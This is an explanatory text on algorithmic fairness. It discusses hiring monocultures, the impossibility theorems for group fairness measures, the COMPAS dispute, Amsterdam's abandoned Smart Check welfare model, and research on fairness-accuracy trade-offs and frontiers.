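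Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the objection confuses rejections with joblessness. Suppose two firms each want one person and three people apply. If both firms use an algorithm that ranks Ana above Ben and Ben above Carl, the first firm rejects Ben and hires Ana. The second firm then hires Ben, because Ana is no longer available. Carl gets no job. If the firms used different algorithms, someone would still get no job, though it might not be Carl. With a fixed number of jobs and applicants, a monoculture leaves as many people out as any other arrangement, a point Hedden and Raghavan credit to Peng and Garg.

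Creel has also argued that people who never get past the algorithm lose the chance of human consideration. Hedden and Raghavan answer that such consideration is worth little to someone who still doesn't get the job. They think a monoculture could even help in one way, because discrimination is easier to find and correct in a single ranking than in the combined effect of dozens.

The argument about numbers is sound where employers fill a set number of vacancies from a ranked list. PSG instead had a continuous supply of vacancies, and its recruiters decided only whether each applicant was good enough. If several firms like this shared an algorithm with a fixed threshold, they could all reject an applicant with a low score without immediately hiring somebody else. Hedden and Raghavan accept that fixed thresholds would change the result, but reply that this objection rests on the assumption that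 there are more jobs when algorithms differ, which they see no reason to expect across a whole economy.

It matters whether the same people are left out every time, even if the number left out stays the same. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that the same people would be left out, because any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. The pymetrics games did not respond to these changes, at least until the 330 days had passed.

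It also matters whether the excluded applicants deserved rejection, and Hedden and Raghavan concede more to the critics when they did not. Suppose each of five employers uses an algorithm that wrongly rejects one good applicant in five. If the algorithms make independent mistakes, all five reject the same good applicant about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵). If the employers share one algorithm, this happens once in five, because an error that would otherwise vary randomly between employers becomes a consistent bias against that applicant.

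Variety also gives weak applicants five chances to be hired, so employers would have to raise their thresholds. Peng and Garg's model allows for this, and variety still leads to better hiring. As the number of firms with independent and equally accurate algorithms grows, the probability that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 1. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a single algorithm combining all the others' scores could do at least as well, but they are unsure whether competing firms could build one.

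Creel would rather have each firm add some randomness to its screening. An applicant whom one firm rejected by chance might then get through at the next, but each firm would be deliberately treating like cases differently. Firms with separate algorithms could treat like cases alike and still make different mistakes from one another. But they would have to stop buying their models from the same few vendors, and an employer has little reason to pay for variety when most of the benefit goes to applicants and other employers.

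## Why definitions of fairness conflict

The four-fifths rule does not test whether a hiring procedure selected the right people, so a model can pass while making far more mistakes about one group than another. Researchers have therefore proposed measures that count mistakes. Each sounds reasonable, but in most real cases neither a model nor a person can satisfy them all.

### Four measures of group fairness

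Group fairness measures compare averages for whole groups, such as men and women. Four of them account for most of the argument.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of people the model flags |
| Equal false positive rates | The share wrongly flagged, among people without the trait |
| Equal false discovery rates | The share wrongly flagged, among people the model flags |
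| Calibration | The share who have the trait, among people with the same score |

The four-fifths rule is a looser form of statistical parity, since it tolerates some difference in selection rates.

Calibration and equal false discovery rates are easy to confuse, but a calibrated score can have different false discovery rates in two groups. Suppose a score of 6 means a 60 per cent risk in both groups, a score of 9 means a 90 per cent risk, and a court flags everyone who scores above 5. If everyone flagged in one group scored 6, the court is wrong about 40 per cent of them. If half of those flagged in the other group scored 6 and half scored 9, it is wrong about 25 per cent.

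### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, turned the conflict between these measures into a public argument. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 and does not use race as an input. ProPublica counted scores of 5 and above as high risk and checked which defendants the police later rearrested. The table combines figures from *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017). The shares rated high risk and the false discovery rates are calculated from the other numbers.

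| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested (base rate) | 39% | 51% |
| Rated high risk | 35% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 23.5% | 44.9% |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested | 47.7% | 28.0% |
| False discovery rate | 41% | 37% |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because of the false positive rates. Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races. Other researchers added that the scores were calibrated, so a score of 8 meant much the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. Both sides' figures were correct, although researchers have reanalysed the data many times since.

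Some critics thought that ProPublica had set its cut-off too low, but Chouldechova found that the gap in false positive rates remained at a higher one. She calculated that if a high-risk rating added 12 months to a sentence, black defendants who would not be rearrested would serve an average of 12 × (0.449 − 0.235), or about 2.6 months, longer than white defendants who would not be rearrested. She counts this as disparate impact even if nobody intends it.

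### Why the numbers cannot all match

Chouldechova proved that the gap has a mathematical cause. Let *p* be a group's base rate, TPR the true positive rate (the share of people with the trait whom the model flags), FPR the false positive rate, and FDR the false discovery rate.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* have the trait, and the model correctly flags TPR × *pN* of them. For each correct flag there are FDR / (1 − FDR) wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the trait gives the false positive rate:

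FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × TPR

In the first section's example of 100 people awaiting trial, the base rate was 20 per cent, half of the flags were wrong, and the model caught 12 of the 20 people with the trait. The formula gives 0.25 × 1 × 0.6, or 15 per cent, which matches the count.

If two groups have different base rates, their false positive, false discovery and true positive rates can't all be equal. In Broward County, the base rates expressed as odds were about 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even with identical false discovery and true positive rates, the false positive rate for black defendants would have been 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9.

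Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, with no threshold. They set three conditions:

- calibration within each group, so that about 30 per cent of the people in each group who score 0.3 have the trait
- the same average score in both groups for people who have the trait
- the same average score in both groups for people who do not have it

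A set of scores can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

The reason takes a few lines of algebra. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, *p*. Let *a* be the average score of people with the trait and *b* the average score of people without it. The group's average is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Setting this equal to *p* and rearranging gives:

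*p* / (1 − *p*) = *b* / (1 − *a*)

If *a* and *b* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too. Perfect prediction is an exception because *a* is then 1 and *b* is 0, which leaves the right-hand side undefined. With imperfect prediction, if the base rates are 40 and 50 per cent and people with the trait average 0.7 in both groups, people without it must average 0.2 in the first group and 0.3 in the second.

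Neither exception helps much in practice. No court or welfare office predicts perfectly. When base rates are equal, giving everybody the same score always meets the conditions, but that score does not distinguish between them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only when one of the exceptions nearly holds. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign, so replacing a model with caseworkers does not avoid it.

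### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam ran into this problem while trying hard to build a fair welfare model. In 2019 its welfare department began designing Smart Check to pick out benefit applications that deserved investigation. Investigators could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

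Officials had reason to be careful because an algorithm had played a part in a national scandal over child care benefits, in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56, but people still made the final decision on the benefit.

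Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version. The bottom two rows of the table follow from the others.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
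| Base rate | about 47% | about 60% |
| True positive rate | about 44% | about 59% |

Flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. But among applicants who had done nothing to warrant investigation, those who were not Dutch were much more likely to be flagged. Applicants from either group could therefore cite a correct figure to accuse the model of bias.

The base rates can be calculated from the wrongly flagged applicants' share of two groups. Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants were 13.70 per cent of all Dutch applicants and 25.86 per cent of those who did not warrant investigation. So 13.70 / 25.86, or 53 per cent, of Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation, and 47 per cent did. Chouldechova's formula then gives false positive rates of 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 26 per cent, for Dutch applicants, and 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or about 44 per cent, for the others.

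The difference in base rates accounts for nearly all of the gap in false positive rates. If non-Dutch applicants had had the same false discovery rate and true positive rate as Dutch ones, their false positive rate would still have been about 43 per cent. Giving them the same false positive and true positive rates as Dutch applicants would have widened the gap in false discovery rates from 6 points to 11. Only 28 per cent of the flags on non-Dutch applicants would then have been wrong, against 40 per cent for Dutch applicants.

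### The measure the city chose

Amsterdam decided to equalise the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in it. Being investigated without cause harms people, and the city wanted to spread that harm equally across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because, in its view, that rate measured the model's efficiency and missed its overall effect on vulnerable groups.

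*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's guide to building fair models, lists questions that can lead to this choice. A developer first decides whether to compare how often the model selects people from each group or how often it makes mistakes about them. The developer then considers whether the labels are trustworthy and whether the intervention punishes people or helps them. If the model is punitive and the labels are trustworthy, a developer concerned about everyone in a group, whatever they have done, arrives at the false positive share. The handbook adds that this measure works even when an office knows little about the people it did not flag.

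The question about labels deserved more attention than it got. The handbook says that developers can generally trust the labels in most datasets. But Smart Check's label was whether an application had been "investigation worthy", and the city admitted that its staff had assigned it partly by subjective interpretation.

### Correcting the model

The first version was biased according to the city's measure. It was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

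The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which organisations seldom do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction to Smart Check, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. So Smart Check had not simply copied the overall pattern of their mistakes. According to Lighthouse Reports, its first version was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

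Developers then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose 50 of 100 Western applicants and 70 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data are labelled "investigation worthy". Counting each labelled Western case as 1.2 cases and each other Western case as 0.8 raises the Western rate to 60 per cent. Counting each labelled non-Western case as about 0.86 and each other non-Western case as about 1.33 lowers the non-Western rate to 60 per cent too. A model trained on the weighted cases is less likely to learn to treat signs of nationality as signs of a faulty application.

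The correction worked in the city's tests. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, states that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

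Lighthouse Reports found that the correction substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The first version had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened too. The city had not checked whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to a smaller group, such as migrant women.

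### The council of welfare recipients

Before the correction, the people Smart Check would assess had asked the city to stop the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, heard about it in late 2021. "Everyone was against it," council member Anke van der Vliet told reporters.

In March 2022 the council advised the city to end the project. According to the City of Amsterdam, the council objected that it was discriminatory to treat facts such as year of birth as signs of fraud, and that the city was using algorithms on people's data without transparency or democratic control. The council also thought it was disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and put the share of fraudulent applications at only about 3 per cent.

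The city removed age and some other variables but continued. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved the system, because its members were afraid of another scandal. The developers were testing whether wrongful investigations fell evenly on different groups, but the council had asked whether the city should use such a system on its residents at all.

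### The pilot and the decision to stop

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model in a pilot that ended in the summer of 2023. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the number of investigations rose, while the chance that an investigation was justified hardly changed.

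The City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is stronger evidence because it is more detailed and rests on tests that the city ran for it on the pilot data. But the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. The model also replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

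Part of the evidence may still be inconclusive. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) warns that auditors often mistake chance variation in small groups for bias. A percentage gap therefore means little without the underlying counts. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. The number for women is 22 per cent higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. If the model had wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the relative difference would be the same, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

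De Koning and others wanted about another year to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination, and the city council later agreed. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Amsterdam then went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the return "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Stopping was defensible because the pilot gave no good evidence that the model was better, but stopping did not help the women whom caseworkers were already investigating without cause. Van der Vliet agreed that the old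 process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this.

### What the theorem explains and what it does not

The impossibility results explain why the gap in false discovery rates grew when the developers corrected the model. The results show that the gaps cannot all be zero, but a more accurate model could narrow several of them at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it says that reducing one kind of bias is mathematically guaranteed to increase another.

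They also did not prevent the city from meeting its own target. A model could flag 30 per cent of each group and be wrong about 40 per cent of the people it flagged, which would give both groups a false positive share of 12 per cent. With base rates of 47 and 60 per cent, the false positive rates would be 23 per cent for Dutch applicants and 30 per cent for others. The model would also find a smaller share of the non-Dutch applications that needed investigation, and a city might dislike either difference.

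The rise in investigations probably had a simpler cause. More than half of the cases in the training data had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with. A model trained on the first group will overestimate risk in the second. If half of the training cases and 7 per cent of live applications deserved investigation, and the two groups were otherwise alike, an application scoring 0.56 would have only about a 9 per cent chance of deserving investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low and raising it would easily have solved this problem.

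Poor labels are harder to fix, because every figure in the comparison depends on them. Of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, the first version flagged about 53, and 35 of those flags were correct according to the records. Suppose staff had been wrong about one in five of the 35. The true false discovery rate would then be about 47 per cent instead of 33, higher than the recorded rate for Dutch applicants. Wrong labels might also explain part of the difference in base rates, and therefore part of the supposed mathematical conflict. No evidence shows that this happened in Amsterdam, and the caseworkers' known bias was in the opposite direction, but nobody could have detected it from the model's error rates.

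Neither the theorem nor the low threshold explains why the bias changed direction. Perhaps the difference between groups that the reweighting corrected for was larger among people the city had chosen to investigate than among applicants in general, so the correction went too far. Chance may also have contributed. Lighthouse Reports does not reach a conclusion about the cause.

### Which measures are about fairness

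If fairness requires several things that cannot occur together, every institution that makes predictions about groups with different base rates is unfair in some way. Some philosophers reject this conclusion, arguing that most of the measures describe a side effect of accurate prediction and have little to do with fairness.

Long argues against requiring equal false positive rates with the example of a caving trip. The organiser must exclude people over six feet tall, for whom the cave is dangerous, but knows only the length of each person's stride. Men and women with the same stride length are equally likely to be too tall, so the measure is calibrated. The organiser excludes everybody above one cut-off. Of the people short enough to go, this wrongly excludes 20 of the 100 women and 40 of the 80 men. The false positive rates are 20 per cent for women and 50 per cent for men, because more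 men are tall and have long strides.

To equalise the rates, the organiser would have to accept some men while excluding women who were no more likely to be too tall. Long thinks this would be less fair. In Long's view, a fair procedure sets the right threshold and applies it to everybody, and so gives proper weight to the interests of everyone who might suffer from a mistake.

Long adds a case in which a high score brings a benefit. If a county gave money to defendants at high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for black defendants, making it harder for them to get the money. The same requirement would help them in a bail hearing. Long does not conclude that COMPAS is fair, since rearrest is a poor proxy for crime and the harm of detention may justify a much higher threshold.

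By contrast, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who raised the moral objection to monocultures with Creel, argued in 2020 that calibration and false discovery rates concern what a decision-maker has reason to believe, whereas fairness concerns how people are treated. She looks instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which reflects how a system balances one kind of mistake against the other. In Broward County, COMPAS made about three false positives for every two false negatives among black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants. Hellman takes such a difference as a sign of possible unfairness, not as proof.

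Long's argument makes that sign less reliable, because a single threshold applied to groups with different base rates will usually produce different ratios, even if the decision-maker weighs each mistake the same for everyone. The ratio is still a useful reason to investigate, particularly where nobody has justified the threshold.

### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden, who later answered critics of monocultures with Raghavan, published the most discussed argument in 2021. He imagines people who each hold a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the mark, reports it as the person's score, and predicts heads if the chance is above 50 per cent. Nobody could predict better, and the algorithm ignores everything except the coin. Hedden then divides the people between two rooms. With invented numbers, the result could look like this:

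| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 60 marked 80%, 40 marked 5% | 50 marked 60%, 50 marked 40% |
| Expected heads | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 24% | 40% |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 40% |

The base rates are equal and the scores are calibrated, but the algorithm fails the other three measures. Calling the algorithm unfair to the people in Room B seems absurd, because their coins are just harder to predict. Hedden concludes that fairness cannot require any of the usual measures except, perhaps, calibration.

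Hedden's example is convincing for coins. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply that she wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. They argue that each score in Hedden's case comes from the person's own coin, whereas most real models judge people by what similar people did in the past. A model that generalises about people may need to meet stricter standards of fairness. A defendant with two prior convictions has no label showing his true chance of rearrest, so his score depends on which other defendants the designer grouped him with and how the police treated them.

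A small change to the coin case supports the reply. Suppose half of the coins in each room have a 90 per cent chance of heads and half have a 10 per cent chance, but somebody has covered the marks in Room B. The algorithm now gives everyone in Room B a score of 50 per cent, which is calibrated because half of them get heads. But a person in Room B with a 10 per cent coin gets a much higher score than someone in Room A with an identical coin, only because of the room. If predicting heads had serious consequences and the threshold were just below 50 per cent, the false positive rate would be 10 per cent in Room A and 100 per cent in Room B.

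This unfairness shows up in the false positive rates but not in a calibration check. That doesn't refute Hedden, whose argument is about what fairness requires, not what guarantees it. But it does give an auditor a reason to compare error rates. A gap in those rates may come from different base rates, coins that are harder to predict, covered marks or bad labels, and only the last two are unfair. In Broward County and Amsterdam, base rates explain much of the gap in false positive rates, but they don't show whether the arrests and investigations behind those base rates were fair.

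Philosophers disagree about calibration too. *Is calibration a fairness requirement* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) argues that violating it is discriminatory in some cases and not in others. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a weaker condition that keeps some of calibration's attractive properties and can hold alongside equal false positive and true positive rates. This is mathematically possible because the weaker condition gives up part of what calibration guarantees, so its value depends on whether that part matters to fairness.

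Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that the choice of measure deserves so much attention, because the statistical properties of an algorithm often have little clear connection to what happens to people. In Amsterdam, a wrong flag could mean a quick paperwork check or an investigator at the door. Both count equally in the false positive share, and a city could equalise that share across groups by wrongly investigating more people in every group.

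## What fairness costs in accuracy

An institution that has chosen a measure of fairness often has to change its model to meet it. Critics say that such changes make the model less accurate. Their basic argument is that a designer who wants only accuracy picks the most accurate rule the data allow. A fairness requirement rules out some of the options, so the best remaining rule can be at most as accurate as the original.

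The argument holds only if the designer had already found the most accurate rule. If not, a fairer rule might also be more accurate. The argument also relies on measuring accuracy against the label. When the label is biased, a rule that looks less accurate in the records may make fewer real mistakes.

### A worked example

Suppose a court decides whether to jail 200 defendants before trial and knows each one's risk of rearrest. Group A has 50 people with a risk of 20 per cent and 50 with a risk of 60 per cent. Group B has 80 people with a risk of 20 per cent and 20 with a risk of 60 per cent. The court considers a needless detention as bad as a release that ends in rearrest, so it jails everyone whose risk is 60 per cent.

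In group A, 60 people would stay out of trouble if released, and the court jails 20 of them, a false positive rate of 33 per cent. In group B, it jails 8 of the 72 such people, or 11 per cent. The table compares this rule with four ways of making the two rates equal. The numbers are averages, so some are not whole numbers.

| Rule | Jailed, A and B | False positive rates, A and B | Needless detentions | Rearrests after release | Total errors |
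|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jail everyone at 60 per cent | 50 and 20 | 33% and 11% | 28 | 26 | 54 |
| Release 33 people from A | 17 and 20 | 11% and 11% | 15 | 46 | 61 |
| Release some from A, jail as many more from B | 37.5 and 32.5 | 25% and 25% | 33 | 31 | 64 |
| Jail 20 more people from B | 50 and 40 | 33% and 33% | 44 | 22 | 66 |
| Release everyone | 0 and 0 | 0% and 0% | 0 | 68 | 68 |

Of the ways to equalise the rates, the second rule adds the fewest errors. It spares 13 people in group A a needless stay in jail, but the police rearrest another 20 whom the court would otherwise have held, so there are about 7 more errors.

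Now suppose that officers patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily and make arrests there for trivial matters they would overlook elsewhere. The records still put the riskier half of group A at 60 per cent, but only 45 per cent of them would commit an offence the court cares about. Releasing the same 33 people then leads to 15 such offences and spares 18 people needless detention, so the number of real errors falls by about 3, even though the court's records would still show a rise of 7.

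The result depends on how distorted the records are. If the true risk were 55 per cent, the release would add about 3 real errors. If it were 45 per cent, the court would do better still by correcting the label and releasing all 50 people, which would remove 5 errors. A fairness constraint is a crude remedy for label bias because the size of the correction depends on the gap between the groups, not on how wrong the records are.

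### An estimate from Broward County

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, make the best-known case that fairness reduces public safety. They treat every detention as equally harmful and weigh that harm against the violent crimes prevented, so the court does best to apply a single risk threshold to everyone, regardless of race.

They prove that equalising detention rates or false positive rates with the least loss also means using thresholds, but generally a different one for each race. A court might have to jail white defendants at a risk of 10 per cent and black defendants only at 20 per cent. Equal base rates would not necessarily remove the need for separate thresholds, because one group could still have more people at the highest risks.

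To estimate the cost, they used records of 3,377 defendants from the data behind the COMPAS dispute. They trained their own model, without using race, to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, and set every rule so that 30 per cent of defendants would be jailed.

| Requirement | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Low-risk people among those jailed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
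| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low-risk" defendants here are those the single threshold would have released. Because the number of people in jail stays the same, each low-risk defendant who is jailed takes the place of a riskier one who is released, as in the third rule of the worked example. For every 100 violent crimes that released defendants would commit under the single threshold, they would commit about 107 under equal false positive rates.

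Under the single threshold, 40 per cent of black defendants and 18 per cent of white ones were jailed. Among people with no later arrest for violence, the figures were 32 and 14 per cent. Corbett-Davies and colleagues do not claim to know whether a court should accept this disparity or the loss of accuracy that comes with reducing it.

Their estimate relies on arrests, but they argue that arrests for violence are less distorted than arrests for minor offences. They cite research in which the racial makeup of people arrested for violent crimes matched both victims' reports and people's accounts of their own offending. That is reasonable support for using these arrests as the measure, though the 7 per cent figure was calculated for only one county and one fixed rate of detention.

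### A reanalysis of COMPAS

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that the supposed loss of accuracy comes from trusting biased arrest records. A fairness constraint that lowers black defendants' risk scores may make the model's predictions of actual offending more accurate. The evidence of bias is strong for drug offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures in which black people made up 29 per cent of those arrested for drug offences but an estimated 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users.

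The study's main dataset has 60,789 COMPAS scores. In several analyses comparing people with similar recorded characteristics, black defendants' scores were 12 to 19 per cent higher than those of comparable defendants. Black defendants were 2.1 times as likely as others to be rated high-risk in the original data, and 2.7 times as likely in the predictions of a standard regression model trained on it. A model that always predicts the more likely answer can exaggerate a group difference in this way, just as averaging many selectors' scores did.

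They next trained a series of models that traded accuracy for more equal rates of high-risk ratings. From the first model to the one with the most equal rates, accuracy fell from 76.0 to 52.5 per cent for black defendants and from 81.9 to 78.2 per cent for everyone else. But the label used to measure accuracy appears to be COMPAS's own rating. If so, these figures show how often each model agreed with COMPAS, not how often it was right.

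A follow-up dataset recorded who reoffended within two years, as far as the authorities knew. The next table is calculated from the article's counts for 1,244 people in that dataset. The article uses "positive" for a high-risk rating in one place and a low-risk rating in another, but only the second meaning fits the counts. The two tests started from different unconstrained models.

| Model | Accuracy, black defendants | Accuracy, others | High-risk ratings, black defendants | High-risk ratings, others |
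|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test, no constraint | 72.6% | 75.8% | 218 of 621 | 82 of 623 |
| First test, equal rates of high-risk ratings | 59.4% | 72.4% | 14 of 621 | 9 of 623 |
| Second test, no constraint | 74.6% | 78.5% | 296 of 621 | 135 of 623 |
| Second test, similar error rates | 74.2% | 77.5% | 156 of 621 | 63 of 623 |

In the first test, the constrained model made the groups nearly equal by rating almost nobody high-risk, much like the rule that releases everyone. High-risk ratings fell from 300 to 23, so the loss of accuracy reflects both that drop and the fairness requirement. Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the number of detentions fixed, so their estimate isolates the requirement's effect.

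Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the lower accuracy need not be a real loss, because what matters is crime, not arrest. They acknowledge that nobody can test this directly, since no reliable data exist on who commits crimes. But we can use their counts to estimate roughly how wrong the arrest records would have to be for the argument to hold.

The constraint moved a net 204 black defendants from high risk to low risk. According to the records, 143 of them, or 70 per cent, reoffended. The change reduced real errors only if fewer than half of the 204 actually reoffended. For that to be true, at least 42 of the 143 records, nearly three in ten, would have to be false or concern something too trivial to count, even if none of the other 61 people reoffended without getting caught.

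Such a large distortion is conceivable for drug possession but much harder to believe for violence. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concede that a constraint could correct too much or too little. They are right that a fairer model can predict crime more accurately while predicting arrests less accurately, but they do not show that this happened with COMPAS. Their criticism is also weaker against the 2017 estimate, which counted only arrests for violent crimes.

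A better argument for releasing the 204 people holds even if the records contain no undetected bias. By the earlier formula for a court's threshold, anyone who thinks a needless detention is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a release that ends in a new offence should release a group with a 70 per cent risk.

The second test provides better evidence that a model can be made fairer with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell by about 0.3 percentage points for black defendants and 1 point for others, while the false positive rate fell from 27 to 8 per cent for black defendants and from 10 to 3 per cent for others. But this model gave fewer high-risk ratings. The number of people rated high-risk who did not reoffend fell from 141 to 39, while the number rated low-risk who did reoffend rose from 151 to 261. These changes nearly cancel out in overall accuracy, which counts both mistakes equally,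 but a court worried about public safety would give more weight to the missed reoffenders.

### Mortgages

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai extend their argument to lending, using an earlier study that Khern-am-nuai co-wrote. In that study, researchers trained a model on US mortgage applications from 2019 and then constrained it to approve black applicants at nearly the same rate as others. The gap in approval rates fell from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for black applicants and from 148,611 to 157,679 for others. Accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points overall and by almost 15 points for black applicants.

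The label, however, was whether a lender had approved the application, not whether the borrower repaid the loan. The fall in accuracy therefore shows only that the new model disagreed with past lenders more often, as anyone who thinks those lenders were biased would want. The study does not show whether the 16,840 additional loans would have been repaid, so it cannot establish whether fairness had a cost.

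### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Each of these studies compares a few rules, but economists can describe all the available rules at once. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) represent each rule by its error rates for two groups. A rule is more accurate if both error rates are lower, and fairer if the gap between them is smaller. One rule beats another if neither its error rates nor the gap is larger and at least one of the three is smaller. The *fairness-accuracy frontier* is the set of rules that no other available rule beats.

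An institution using a rule off the frontier could improve one measure without worsening any other, but on the frontier it has to choose which to prioritise. A utilitarian would minimise total errors, a follower of Rawls would minimise the errors of the worse-off group, and a strict egalitarian would minimise the gap between the groups' error rates.

Where the frontier lies depends on the measure of fairness. In the worked example, jailing everyone at 60 per cent produces errors for 30 per cent of group A and 24 per cent of group B. Releasing 33 people from group A raises its error rate to 37 per cent and leaves group B's unchanged. This second rule is therefore less accurate and, by Liang and colleagues' main measure, less fair, although it equalises false positive rates and almost equalises detention rates.

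Finding the frontier in practice is a statistical problem because an apparent improvement in a small sample may be due to chance. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) develops tests of whether an existing rule is on the frontier. These tests require the outcome for every person in the sample, which a bail court never has.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, remove that requirement and allow separate measures for accuracy and fairness. They assume that the existing rule was right in every case with a missing outcome, which makes it as hard as possible to beat. If another rule still has lower errors for both groups and no larger gap in selection rates, it is better whatever the missing outcomes were.

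Suppose a rule recommends jail for all 100 people with a certain file. Judges released 80 of them, and the police rearrested 20 of those. The rule was wrong about the other 60 released. Releasing all 100 would be wrong about the 20 who were rearrested. Even if it were also wrong about all 20 people the judges jailed, it would make 40 errors, fewer than the rule's 60.

The method avoids the mistake of assuming that jailed people would behave like released ones, but this caution means it may miss a real improvement. In the earlier example of relatives who promised to bring defendants back, the judge released 50 people out of 100, and 5 of them missed a hearing. A rule that jailed everyone would be wrong about at least 45 people, and one that released everyone might be wrong about as many as 55, so the test would reach no conclusion.

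This version of the method works only for yes-or-no outcomes, and only if judges have released some people of every type. As of October 2026, Liu and colleagues had not applied it to real data.

### Equally accurate models

Many models in use may be off the frontier, meaning they could be fairer without being less accurate. Training involves random choices, such as which cases to train on and in what order, so two runs of the same program can produce equally accurate models that make different mistakes. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*. For example, two hiring models might each misjudge 20 of 100 applicants, wrongly accepting ten and wrongly rejecting ten. One might wrongly reject eight women and two men, while the other wrongly rejects five of each.

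Emily Black and colleagues argued in 2024 that firms should look for *less discriminatory algorithms* before using a model. They write, in a passage quoted by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, that there are "almost always multiple possible models with equivalent accuracy". They would put the duty to search on the firm because a rejected applicant doesn't have the firm's data or engineers.

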